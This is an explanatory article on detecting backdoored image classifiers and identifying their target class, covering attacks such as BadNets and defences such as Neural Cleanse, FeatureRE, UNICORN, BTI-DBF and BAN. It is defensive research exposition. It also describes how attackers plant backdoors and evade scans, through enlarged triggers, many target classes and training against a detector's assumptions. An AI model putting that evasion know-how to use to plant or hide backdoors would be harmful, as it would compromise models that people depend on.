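# Finding the target class of a backdoored image classifier

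## What is the target class, and what does the defender have to work with?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list: a digit, say, or a breed of dog, or a type of traffic sign. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and nobody can simply read a network's rules off its learned weights. That leaves room for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody trains into the model and that appears only when the input carries a particular pattern, the trigger. On ordinary pictures the model does its job. On a picture with the trigger it returns a label that the attacker chose beforehand, and this label is the target class. Since the late 2010s researchers have been building methods that work out the target class from the finished model, without the attacker's data and without ever seeing the trigger. (Much of this literature says "trojan" where the rest says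 "backdoor". The two words mean the same thing.)

### A sticker that turns any sign into one sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the basic attack in *BadNets*. They stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and their backdoored classifier labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) describe a stronger version in which the sticker works on every kind of sign. Their classifier distinguishes the 43 kinds of sign in a German benchmark, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. Before training the network, they picked one of the 43 labels at random as the backdoor's target. They stamped a white square, 4 pixels by 4, into the bottom right corner of 10% to 20% of the training images, depending on the experiment, and changed the label of every stamped image to the chosen one, whatever sign it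 showed.

Ordinary training is enough to plant the backdoor, because it pushes the network to reproduce whatever labels it gets. The stamped images show many different signs and have only the white square in common, so the easy way to get their labels right is to classify them by the square alone. The network still learns the real signs from the unstamped images, which are the large majority.

The finished model put 97.40% of stamped test images into the target class. On clean images it was right 96.51% of the time, against 96.83% for the same network trained on clean data. Someone testing the model on their own photographs will not notice that 0.32-point difference.

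The 97.40% is the attack success rate. In their survey of the field, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{test}}}\big[f(T(x)) = t\big],$$

where $f$ is the model, $T$ the operation that adds the trigger, $t$ the target class and $x$ an image from the test set. Read literally, this also counts images that belong to $t$ anyway. With ten equally common classes, a trigger that does nothing would still score about 10% on an accurate clean model. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, avoid this by counting only images from the classes that the attacker wanted to redirect.

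Attackers can get the same result in other ways. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) describes clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and keeps their labels, so a person checking the training set finds no mislabelled images. An attacker with access to the trained model can also edit its weights directly. In both cases, the defender faces the same question about the finished model.

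### Which class counts as the target

A source class is a true class whose images the attacker wants to redirect. In the German traffic-sign model all 42 other signs are source classes, which makes it an all-to-one attack. A one-to-one attack has a single source class. The Post-it note is an example: Gu and colleagues trained that model to read stop signs as speed limits, and the sticker had no job to do on a warning sign. (They call this a "single target attack", a confusing name, since an all-to-one attack has a single target too.)

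*UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) puts all such attacks into one notation. An attack consists of a trigger and a set of ordered pairs $(s, t)$, where images from source class $s$ are misclassified as target class $t$. The two classes in a pair must differ, and no source may have more than one target. For a model with $K$ classes, an all-to-one attack has $K-1$ pairs with the same $t$, and a one-to-one attack has one pair. Attacks with several sources and one target lie in between. All of these attacks have a single target class, but for a one-to-one attack the defender would also want to know the source class, for example that stop signs are the images at risk.

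An all-to-all attack has no single target class, because the trigger moves every class to some other class. In the version that Gu and colleagues built for handwritten digits, a triggered image of digit $i$ is classified as $i+1$, so every digit is the target of one other digit, and the correct answer is a list of ten pairs. Such a backdoor is not hard to plant. More than 99% of triggered digits were classified as the attack intended, and the model's accuracy on clean digits was very slightly better than the baseline's. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2019) treats an all-to-all attack as $K$ one-to-one attacks that share a trigger, which at least gives a defender something well defined to look for. Most work on attacks and defences assumes a single target, and *MM-BD* lists all-to-all attacks among those that can evade defences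 built on that assumption.

A backdoor intended to be one-to-one can behave more like an all-to-one backdoor in the trained model. Even when an attacker poisons only a single source-target pair, the network may also assign images from other classes to the target if they carry the trigger. Xiang, Miller and colleagues call this "collateral damage".

### What the defender holds

The methods for finding a target class are mostly for defenders who have the finished model but not its training data, so they cannot search the data for stamped images as someone who controls the training could. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis call this the post-training scenario. Their examples are the user of a phone app, a customer who outsourced the training, and the owner of an old system whose training data are missing. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, built its TrojAI programme around the same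 situation. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that many organisations take models from vendors and open repositories and see little or none of the training data.

*MM-BD* gives the clearest account of what the defender has to work with. The defender has the model and, in most methods, a small set of clean images that covers every class, but doesn't have the training set or any example of the trigger. The defender also has no clean model for the same task to compare with, which almost follows from the set-up, since anyone who had one would use it instead of the suspect model. The defender doesn't know in advance whether there is a backdoor.

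The clean images are too few to train a replacement model but enough to probe the suspect one. Methods differ in how much clean data and model access they need. *MM-BD* needs no clean images to detect a backdoor. *Model X-ray* (2024) needs a small clean set and the label the model returns for each input, but not the model's weights or scores. It claims to identify the target only when a single class is infected. Wang, Yao and colleagues ran their *Neural Cleanse* scans on the original training images, although their threat model suggests the method needs less. They report that test images work about as well.

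If the defender has a trustworthy replacement, it makes sense to discard the model, and perhaps nobody needs to know the target class. But Reese and colleagues point out that discarding an expensive model is often impractical. A defender who keeps the model needs to know the target class because it affects how much harm the attack can do. A sticker that turns stop signs into speed limits can send a car through a junction, whereas one that turns speed limits into stop signs makes the car brake unnecessarily. Knowing the class also narrows down which outputs to distrust. Xiang, Miller and colleagues want to identify it partly so that a user with no replacement could still rely on decisions for classes outside the attack. With the traffic-sign model, the user would need to distrust only one of the 43 labels.

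The defender also needs to know the target class to reconstruct the trigger, because the search has to aim at some class, and repair depends on a trigger reconstructed for the right one. Wang, Yao and colleagues took the trigger they had reconstructed for the target class of the traffic-sign model, pasted it onto a fifth of the images in a clean sample, kept the correct labels, and trained the model on the sample for one more pass. The attack success rate of the real sticker fell from 97.40% to 0.14%, while clean accuracy fell from 96.51% to 92.91%. Extra training on clean images alone left the attack success rate at 95.69%. Their clean sample was a tenth of the original training data, so a real post-training defender would have to find a substitute. Reese and colleagues still consider the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem.

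### Three tasks and three errors

"Finding the backdoor" can mean several things, and a method may be good at one of them and poor at another. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports on a competition that made three of them separate tasks. For detection, teams received a mixture of clean and backdoored networks and had to tell which were which. For target label prediction, teams knew that every network had an all-to-one backdoor and had to name the target class, which is forced-choice identification. For trigger synthesis, teams again received only backdoored networks and had to mark the trigger's location and shape on the image.

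The winning team in target label prediction identified 98.6% of the target classes correctly. The same team won trigger synthesis with an average overlap of 28.4% between its predicted trigger regions and the true ones (the shared area divided by the combined area). So a method can identify the target class very accurately while recovering the trigger only roughly. These teams could learn from 500 networks with the answers provided, which the defender described above does not have.

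Forced choice is also easier than the defender's real job in that "none of them" is never the right answer. A method that reports whichever class needs the smallest trigger could score well on backdoored models and still be useless for telling whether a model is backdoored, since a clean model also has a class that needs the smallest trigger.

A defender who does not know whether a model has a backdoor can make three kinds of error. A missed backdoor is a backdoored model that passes inspection. A false accusation is a clean model reported as backdoored. A wrong label is an innocent class flagged in a backdoored model, alongside or instead of the true target. Wrong labels are easy to overlook in published results, because detection scores count a backdoored model as caught whichever class the defender flagged.

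In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts and correctly identified which were backdoored. But they also flagged 23 non-target labels along with the true target in a face-recognition model with 1,283 people, and one in another face model. They argue that this does no harm in practice because the extra labels really are easier to reach than the rest, and patching them too lowers accuracy by less than 1%. That seems right if the defender intends to patch every flagged label, but a list of 24 names doesn't show which person the attacker meant to impersonate.

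### The shortcut inequality

Most methods for finding the target class build on one idea, which Wang, Yao and colleagues describe in terms of shortcuts. A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each class. Moving every image of every other sign into the "yield" region should normally take a large change, but if "yield" is the target class, turning sixteen pixels white is enough.

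Write $|T_t|$ for the size of the trigger, which for a patch is roughly the number of pixels it covers. Write $\delta_{\forall\to i}$ for the size of the smallest change that sends every image to class $i$ when somebody applies the same change to all of them. If $t$ is the target class, the claim is

$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i \ne t}\, \delta_{\forall\to i}.$$

The first half follows almost from logic alone. The trigger is itself a change that sends every image to $t$, so the smallest such change cannot be bigger than the trigger and may well be smaller. In the traffic-sign model, the attacker's trigger was a white square of size 16, and the search in *Neural Cleanse* found a trigger of size 14.71 (the size can be fractional because the search may cover only part of a pixel). In one of the face models, the attacker's square had size 3,481, and a trigger of size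 311 was enough.

Real triggers do not work on every image, so Xiang, Miller and Kesidis look for the smallest change that moves at least a fraction $\pi$ of the images. The bound then holds as long as $\pi$ does not exceed the trigger's success rate on those images. A one-to-one backdoor's trigger may have no effect on images from most classes, so the defender has to compare pairs of classes by asking how small a change moves images of $s$ to $t$. With 43 signs, that means comparing 1,806 ordered pairs instead of 43 classes.

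The second half of the inequality is an assumption, which Wang, Yao and colleagues introduce with the word "intuitively" and do not prove. It is a claim about the clean classes, and planting a backdoor in one class does not make the other 42 hard to reach. An attacker can also close the gap by using a bigger trigger. When Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged the white square beyond 14 by 14 pixels, the target class no longer stood out. Xiang, Xiong and Li also warn of "intrinsic backdoors", small triggers that exist for some pairs of classes in models that nobody attacked. The size of the gap therefore has to be measured for each kind of model and each set of classes.

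Even where the gap is real, using it means comparing classes with one another, which requires most of them to be clean. *Neural Cleanse* explicitly assumes this. An all-to-all attack violates the assumption, and so can any backdoor in a two-class model, which has too few classes for the target to be an outlier. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) addresses the two-class case, in which both classes may be targets, by judging each class separately against a fixed threshold.

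## How does Neural Cleanse scan the classes?

According to Wang and colleagues, the only defences evaluated before Neural Cleanse assumed that the model had a backdoor and tried to remove it. Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor by treating each class in turn as the target and searching for the smallest trigger that makes the model classify images of the other classes as that class. It then checks whether one class needed an unusually small trigger. For the traffic-sign model, this means running 43 searches and comparing 43 trigger sizes.

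### The search for one class

The search has to adjust a trigger gradually, so it needs a description of triggers that allows small changes. Neural Cleanse uses two arrays. The pattern $\Delta$ holds a colour for every pixel of the image, and the mask $m$ holds an opacity between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Stamping an image $x$ gives

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\, x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\, \Delta_{i,j,c},$$

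where $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column and $c$ is one of the colour channels. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image. Where it is 0, the image stays as it was, and at 0.5 the result is the average of the two. The white square on the traffic signs corresponds to a mask with sixteen 1s in one corner and 0s everywhere else.

Earlier attackers used only opacities of 0 and 1. The defender also allows values in between, because gradient descent can lower an opacity from 0.4 to 0.3 but can't gradually change one that must be either 0 or 1.

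For a candidate class $y_t$, the search then solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X,$$

where $A(x, m, \Delta)$ is the stamped image, $f$ is the model and $X$ is the set of clean images. The first term, $\ell$, is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the candidate class. It is close to zero when the model confidently puts the stamped image in that class, and it grows as the probability falls. The second term contains the L1 norm of the mask, $|m|$, which is the sum of all its opacities. Ten opaque pixels have size 10, and so do twenty half-transparent ones. The size of the best mask found is the class's detection statistic.

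The search adjusts only $m$ and $\Delta$. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, it adjusts 1,024 opacities in $m$ and 3,072 colour values in $\Delta$. The model's weights stay fixed, but the defender needs access to them to compute gradients.

The penalty depends on the mask and not on the pattern, so a bright white pixel adds as much to the penalty as one that nearly matches the picture underneath. The search can therefore use whatever colours work best, which probably explains why complicated colouring didn't help the attacker much. Wang and colleagues replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels in four models, and the scan detected the backdoor in all four. They also tried triangles and checkerboards on traffic signs, and these didn't defeat the scan either.

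Every class has some trigger, whether or not anyone planted one. If the mask is 1 everywhere, the stamped image is $\Delta$, so any picture that the model assigns to the candidate class works as $\Delta$. The smallest trigger for any class of the traffic-sign model therefore has a size of at most 1,024, and the scan has to find that smallest size for each class.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the mask's size counts relative to the cross-entropy. With $\lambda = 0.001$, removing an opaque pixel lowers the mask term by 0.001, so the total loss falls if the cross-entropy rises by less than that. If $\lambda$ is zero, a mask can cover the whole picture without penalty, and if it is very large, the loss is lowest for an empty mask that redirects nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the trigger keeps redirecting more than 99% of the clean images.

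The schedule for $\lambda$ is in *visualizer.py*, the part of the published code that runs the search (Wang, 2018). $\lambda$ starts at zero, so the search first looks for any trigger that works, however big. After ten consecutive steps with at least 99% success, the code sets $\lambda$ to a small starting value. From then on, it multiplies $\lambda$ by 1.5 after ten steps in a row with at least 99% success, and divides it by about 1.84 after ten in a row below 99%. The mask shrinks until it stops working, grows back a little, and shrinks again. The code returns the smallest mask that reached 99% at any point. It can stop early once $\lambda$ has both risen and fallen and 20 steps have passed without improving the best size by more than 1%.

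The 99% threshold is higher than the planted square's 97.40% success rate on traffic signs, so the square's size isn't a guaranteed upper limit on the size of the trigger that the search finds. In practice, the search still found a smaller trigger, because it can use any pattern the network learned to respond to, not just the attacker's exact square. Wang and colleagues report that the choice of 99% makes little difference to detection.

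A bigger worry is that gradient descent may not find the smallest trigger. It can settle on a solution that no small adjustment improves, even though a much smaller trigger exists elsewhere, so the size it returns is only an upper bound on the minimum. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, 2022) gives an example from a normally trained model, where the trigger had to make the model classify pictures of loggerhead turtles as another class. The trigger from Neural Cleanse changed about 27,000 pixels and worked on 28% of the turtles, while the one from Tao's method changed 822 pixels and worked on 70%.

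Comparing pixel counts is slightly unfair, because Neural Cleanse minimises total opacity and a faint mask can cover many pixels while adding little opacity. But the success rates show that the search did fail. A failed search makes a class look harder to reach than it is. This usually does the scan little harm if the class is clean, but if it is the target class, the scan can miss the backdoor.

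Other implementations of the scan may also minimise a different norm. A later one, in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.transformer.poisoning*, uses the L2 norm by default instead of the L1 norm. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared opacities. A hundred pixels at opacity 0.1 and ten opaque pixels both have an L1 norm of 10, but their L2 norms are 1 and 3.16. An L2 penalty therefore favours faint, spread-out masks, so a scan with that default differs slightly from the one that Wang and colleagues evaluated.

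### From 43 sizes to an accusation

Once the loop over the classes is finished, the defender has a size $s_i$ for each class and must decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. Comparing it with the mean and standard deviation would work poorly, since an extreme value pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. Neural Cleanse uses the median $M$ of the sizes and the median absolute deviation, or MAD:

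$$\mathrm{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_j\, |s_j - M|.$$

To compute it, one takes each class's distance from the median and then finds the median of those distances. A single extreme class hardly affects either number. The anomaly index of class $i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{|s_i - M|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}.$$

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. As Wikipedia's *Median absolute deviation* explains, half of a normal distribution lies between its first and third quartiles, so the MAD is the distance from the centre to either quartile. That distance is 0.6745 standard deviations. Schmidt also obtains this value in *Normalized Median Absolute Deviation* by simulating a hundred million random draws. Dividing 1 by 0.6745 gives 1.4826.

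Wang and colleagues flag a class when its index exceeds 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. The second condition excludes classes with unusually large triggers, which can be just as far from the median, because a class that is hard to reach shows no sign of a backdoor. They describe an index above 2 as a probability of more than 95% that the class is an outlier. This interpretation assumes a normal distribution and is misleading when there are many classes. They acknowledge that trigger sizes can't be negative and are asymmetrically distributed, but cite later statistical work to support using the MAD anyway.

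The authors' code comes with a sample backdoored traffic-sign model, which is useful for seeing the arithmetic. The median size over the 43 classes is 64.47, the deviation is 13.24, and label 33 has a trigger of size 16.12. Its index is

$$a_{33} = \frac{64.47 - 16.12}{13.24} = 3.65.$$

The scan flags no other label. The cut-off here is $64.47 - 2 \times 13.24 = 37.99$, so it would flag any class for which it found a trigger smaller than about 38 pixels.

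The formula gives exactly the 3.652 printed in the sample output when 13.24 is the whole denominator, with no further multiplication by 1.4826. Either the 13.24 already includes that factor, although the output labels it simply "MAD", or the code leaves the factor out.

The printed MAD already includes the factor of 1.4826. The unrounded median and the unrounded size for label 33 are both whole multiples of 1/255, the step between brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image (16,439/255 and 4,110/255). With 43 classes, the raw MAD is the difference between two such sizes, so it should also be a multiple of 1/255. The printed value, 13.238736, is not, but dividing it by 1.4826 gives 8.9294, or 2,277/255, which is therefore the raw MAD. Someone who multiplied the printed value by 1.4826 again would get an index of 2.46, and the same mistake could push a somewhat less obvious target below the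 threshold.

### The six models

Wang and colleagues tested the scan on six backdoored models. They made four by stamping training images with a white square that covered roughly 1% of the image. The other two came from the inventors of the Trojan Attack, which doesn't need the original training data. In that attack, an attacker chooses neurons in a trained network, designs a trigger that activates them strongly, and retrains the network to associate the trigger with the target class. The triggers in these two models covered 7% of the image.

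| Model | Classes | Size of attacker's trigger | Size of trigger found | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 16 | 12.00 | 0 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 16 | 14.71 | 0 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 | 23 |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 576 | 171.11 | 0 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.24 | 1 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0 |

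The smallest trigger's anomaly index was above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean counterpart. The same was true when Wang and colleagues ran the scan with half of the test images instead of the training images. For PubFig that was 325 photographs, about five per person, so the scan doesn't seem to need a large clean set.

The six matched pairs provide limited evidence about clean models. They include only five different clean models, because the two Trojan models started from the same clean network. Even if 45% of clean models were wrongly flagged, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false positives in five independent models. Later tests on many more models give a better estimate of the rate.

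For the two Trojan models, the scan identified the right class but didn't really recover the attacker's trigger. The triggers it found were about eleven and six times smaller than the originals and lay in a different part of the image. To compare the neurons that the two triggers activated, Wang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most for each trigger, and divided the number that the two groups shared by the number in either group. The result was between 0.58 and 0.89 for the four white-square models, but only 0.10 and 0.12 for the Trojan models. Wang and colleagues think the Trojan Attack disturbs other neurons as a side effect, so that many different patterns activate the backdoor. The search only has to find one of these patterns to identify the class.

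The wrongly flagged classes are more of a problem. They come from the threshold, since the search ranked the classes well. In all six models the target class had the smallest trigger, which Wang and colleagues describe as much smaller than that of any clean class. A defender who named only the class with the smallest trigger would have been right every time. Flagging every class with an index above 2 added 23 clean classes in YouTube Face, where the target's index was 3.91, and one in Trojan Square.

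Wang and colleagues defend these labels by saying that the classes really are easier to reach. That is nearly true by definition, because a high index on the small side means that the search found a small trigger. The defence would be more convincing if the same people were easy to impersonate in the clean YouTube Face model, since the weakness would then plausibly lie in the faces themselves. But the clean model's smallest trigger had an index below 2, so the scan flagged nobody there. Training in the backdoor may have made some other classes easier to reach, or the trigger sizes in the clean model may have been more spread out, which would lower every index. Wang and colleagues don't discuss the difference between the two models.

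The number of wrong labels also depends on how one runs the scan. The full scan flagged 23 of the 1,282 non-target classes in the backdoored model. A version that needs less computation, because it estimates the spread of sizes from only some of the classes, flagged 9. The 23 flagged classes are 1.8% of the non-target classes, close to the 2.3% that would fall more than two standard deviations below the mean by chance if the sizes were normally distributed. I therefore don't think a defender should treat any one of those 23 flags as strong evidence that the class is the target.

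### Larger triggers

When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on the traffic signs, the search found larger triggers. Once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, the target class's anomaly index fell below 2.

For a clean class, the search has to change enough of the picture to make the model assign it to that class. For the target class, it can instead reproduce enough of the planted trigger to set off the backdoor. The penalty $\lambda|m|$ in the loss function steers the search towards whichever option needs less opacity. The target class therefore stands out as long as the trigger needs much less opacity than an ordinary change to the picture. Once the two need about the same amount, the target's mask has an ordinary size, and no rule based only on mask sizes can identify it.

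The square had to be surprisingly large to escape detection. In the sample model, the cut-off was a size of about 38. If the clean classes in this experiment needed triggers similar in size to that model's, detection was guaranteed only for squares of up to 6 by 6, or 36 pixels. A 14 by 14 square has 196 pixels, so the search must have found triggers much smaller than the attacker's, as it did for PubFig, probably because a network trained on a large square also responds to part of it. An attacker who trained the network to ignore partial squares might therefore escape detection with a smaller square, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

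The largest detectable trigger covered 18% of the image for digits, 19% for traffic signs (14 by 14 pixels) and 39% for YouTube Face. Neural Cleanse attributes the variation to the number of classes, arguing that with more classes, it takes a bigger change to move every image into a clean class, so a larger trigger can still be detected. Three tasks with three different networks are weak evidence for this, and digits and traffic signs have almost the same limit despite having 10 and 43 classes.

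Planting several triggers for the same target class does not hide the class in this way. The statistic is the size of the smallest trigger, so adding triggers can only lower it or leave it unchanged. When Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all leading to one traffic sign, a single run found only one. Finding one trigger is enough to identify the class but not to repair the model. Three rounds of scanning and patching brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

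### Many target classes

Giving each of several classes its own trigger causes a different failure. On traffic signs, the outlier test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. The trigger searches still worked, since every target had a smaller reconstructed trigger than every clean class, and the targets' reconstructed triggers looked like the planted ones.

A target's anomaly index is its distance from the median size divided by the MAD. Having many targets lowers this index because it moves the median towards the targets and increases the MAD. Suppose 13 of the 43 classes are targets, and they have the 13 smallest sizes. The median is the 22nd smallest size overall, so it is only the ninth smallest of the 30 clean sizes. The MAD is the 22nd smallest distance from the median. Since the targets are generally the farthest classes from the median, the MAD is also the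 22nd smallest of the 30 clean distances, well above the middle of the clean group.

Consider a made-up example with roughly the proportions of the sample model, where the clean sizes follow a normal distribution with mean 64 and standard deviation 13, and every target has size 16. A target's index falls from about 3.6 with one target to about 2.5 with eight and about 1.7 with thirteen, even though the triggers are no larger. In the real models, the index fell below the threshold with somewhat fewer targets, which is unsurprising because real sizes are less regular.

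The limit was higher in the other models, at 29% to 37% of the classes compared with 19% for traffic signs. The scan could handle up to 3 targets among 10 digits, 24 among the 65 people in PubFig and 375 among the 1,283 in YouTube Face. The share at which the test fails depends on how far the targets' trigger sizes are from those of the clean classes and how widely the clean classes' sizes vary.

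Using so many targets may make the attack less effective. In YouTube Face, the average attack success rate dropped noticeably once more than 15.6% of the classes had triggers. But the digit, traffic-sign and PubFig models could learn a separate trigger for every class without losing accuracy on clean images, so an attacker can exceed the scan's limit on those models with little downside.

A defender who sorted the sizes might still notice a gap between a group of small triggers and the rest, which the anomaly index doesn't measure. Wang and colleagues suggest inspecting the reconstructed triggers by eye, or patching every class without deciding which ones are targets. In a traffic-sign model with a backdoor for each of its 43 classes, patching them all with the reconstructed triggers reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

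## How do scans search for triggers that are not small patches?

A mask and a fixed pattern describe a sticker well, but many triggers are unlike stickers. In a blend, the attacker mixes a faint copy of another picture, such as a cartoon cat, into the whole image. A filter recolours the photograph, as Instagram's filters do. A warp bends the image slightly, moving pixels without adding anything. Some attackers train a neural network to compute a different change for every image, so there is no single pattern to find.

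### When the mask does not fit

Suppose an attacker blends a pattern at 10% opacity into 32 by 32 pixel traffic signs. The mask for this trigger has 1,024 entries of 0.1, so its size is about 102. In the sample traffic-sign model, the median class needed a trigger of size 64, and Neural Cleanse would not flag a class whose trigger was larger than 38. The blended pattern only shows that the target's smallest trigger has a size of at most about 102, which is too high a limit to distinguish the target from the clean classes.

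The scan doesn't always miss blends, because the network may respond to part of the pattern, as it seems to with large squares. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) count blends among the attacks that suit a pixel mask. They ran Neural Cleanse on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. For the backdoor's target class, Neural Cleanse found a trigger that worked on 90.75% of test images when the backdoor used a blend and 92.40% when it used a patch.

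Warps are harder to find because no mask and pattern can reproduce them. A warp gives each pixel the colour of a nearby point, so the change depends on the picture. It changes nothing in a plain blue sky, but along the edge of a wing it gives some sky pixels the colour of metal, and the reverse. Neural Cleanse can only pull a given pixel towards the same colour in every image, so the size of the planted trigger puts no upper limit on the size of the mask it finds. Unless the backdoor also responds to some fixed pattern, the target class needs about as large a mask as the other classes do.

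In the same test, the triggers Neural Cleanse produced worked on only 62% of images when the backdoor used a warp, and on 64% to 74% for three filters. Neural Cleanse detected 19 of 20 models with patch backdoors, but only 8 of 20 with warps and 2 of 20 with a filter. In an earlier test by the same group, K-Arm, another mask-based scan, detected all 20 models with patch backdoors, 9 of 20 with warps, none of 20 with filters, and 2 of 20 with triggers that differed from image to image.

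### FeatureRE: the same features on every triggered image

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) moves part of the search from the pixels to inside the network. Its method, FeatureRE, splits the network in two at the last convolutional layer. The first part, $h$, turns an image into a long list of numbers, called its features, and the second part, $g$, turns the features into a label.

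A trigger has to work whatever else the picture shows. One paper argues that a small group of features must therefore take nearly the same values on every triggered image, and that $g$, the part of the network that turns features into a class, must return the target class whatever the remaining features are. The paper tested this by planting six kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 networks, including patches, filters and warps, and picking out the 3% of neurons that mattered most to each. Most triggered images activated these neurons to a similar degree, and clean images did not.

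For each candidate class $y_t$, FeatureRE solves

$$\min_{F,\,m}\; \ell\big(y_t,\; g((1-m)\odot h(x) + m\odot t)\big), \qquad t = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in X}\big(m\odot h(F(x))\big).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the mask $m$ now selects features instead of pixels. $F$ is a neural network that alters an image, so it can represent a warp or a filter. The method runs the altered images through $h$ and averages the features that $m$ selects to get $t$. It then replaces the same features of a clean image with $t$ and checks whether $g$ returns the candidate class.

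Without limits, $F$ could simply repaint every picture as a member of the candidate class. FeatureRE therefore imposes three:

- $F(x)$ must stay close to $x$, with a mean squared difference of at most 0.15.
- The selected features must vary little across the altered images, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25.
- The mask may cover at most 5% of the features.

The method flags a class as a target if overwriting the features succeeds more than 80% of the time. It tests each class separately, so it doesn't need most classes to be clean, and it detected 9 of 10 all-to-all backdoors. But the success rate is measured on edited features, not on images run through the whole model. Only the limit on variation connects the two, by keeping the features of altered images close to $t$.

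FeatureRE caught 18 of 20 backdoors that used filters, 18 of 20 that used warps and 19 of 20 with image-dependent triggers. Wang, Mei and colleagues then trained a backdoor to break FeatureRE's assumption, by adding a penalty that tied the backdoor's features to the ordinary ones. Detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The model's accuracy on clean images also fell, from 94.34% with an ordinary patch backdoor to 87.36%, and a customer who knew what accuracy to expect might well notice the drop.

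### UNICORN: learning the space in which the trigger is a patch

The 2023 method UNICORN keeps the mask and pattern from Neural Cleanse but applies them after transforming the image:

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot\Delta\big).$$

If the transformation $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the stamping formula of Neural Cleanse. If $\phi$ converts the image into frequencies, for example, changing a few entries of $\phi(x)$ can alter every pixel. A trigger that covers the whole picture may therefore be small in another representation. UNICORN searches for that representation together with the mask and the pattern, using two neural networks, $P$ in place of $\phi$ and $Q$ in place of $\phi^{-1}$.

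The search now adjusts two whole networks, so it needs tight constraints. Without a stamp, the two networks must leave the image almost unchanged, so that $Q(P(x)) \approx x$. The mask may cover only about 10% of the transformed image. The final image must also look like the original, scoring at least 0.85 on SSIM, a standard measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1.

The last constraint uses the idea behind FeatureRE. UNICORN takes a small group of features from a stamped image, combines them with the remaining features of a different clean image, and requires the model to return the candidate class. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested this idea on a network with a known patch backdoor. They replaced the features unrelated to the backdoor with those of 100 random clean images, and the attack still succeeded 95.32% of the time.

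Both the wider family and this feature constraint were necessary. Removing the constraint lowered the average success of the recovered triggers from 94% to about 65% on one type of network. Adding it to Neural Cleanse, which has no transformation, raised success on a filter backdoor only from 63.63% to 70.35%, and detection accuracy only from 52.5% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%.

UNICORN reports a class as a target if its recovered trigger works on more than 90% of images, so the mask's size limits the search but isn't used to rank the classes. It detected all 20 filter triggers and 18 of 20 warp triggers. The scan takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

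### BTI-DBF and BAN: starting without a candidate class

FeatureRE and UNICORN still run a separate search for every class. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, begin with something that the defender already has, clean images with correct labels. Their method, BTI-DBF, first works out which features the model needs for its ordinary job. In the notation used above, it looks for a feature mask $m$ that solves

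$$\min_{m}\; \ell\big(y,\, g(m\odot h(x))\big) - \ell\big(y,\, g((1-m)\odot h(x))\big),$$

where $y$ is the image's true label. The first term is small when the selected features are enough to recognise the image. The second has a minus sign, so the objective rewards a mask that leaves too little in the remaining features to recognise anything. Those remaining features are where the method expects the backdoor.

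The second step generates altered images whose benign features stay close to those of the originals while their other features move as far away as possible. Neither step requires choosing a candidate target class. The defender then runs the generated images through the model to see which class it assigns them. If the other features belong to a backdoor, that class is the target, and the defender has found it with one search instead of one per class.

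The method therefore depends on the first step dividing the features correctly, and *BAN* (2024) identifies a flaw in that step. The objective does not limit the size of $m$, and selecting more features makes the first term smaller, so the optimisation can end with a mask full of ones. Every feature then counts as benign, and the second step has no backdoor features to push. *BAN* constrains the mask so that it keeps only the features needed for recognition.

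BAN also looks for the backdoor without altering any images. It adds noise to the network's weights, choosing the noise that most increases the loss on clean images. In a backdoored model, this tends to activate the backdoor as though the trigger were present. Many clean images should then be classified as the target class, which makes that class the natural guess. The approach needs no description of the trigger, so in principle it can handle both warps and patches. It does assume that disturbing the weights affects the backdoor before it affects everything else.

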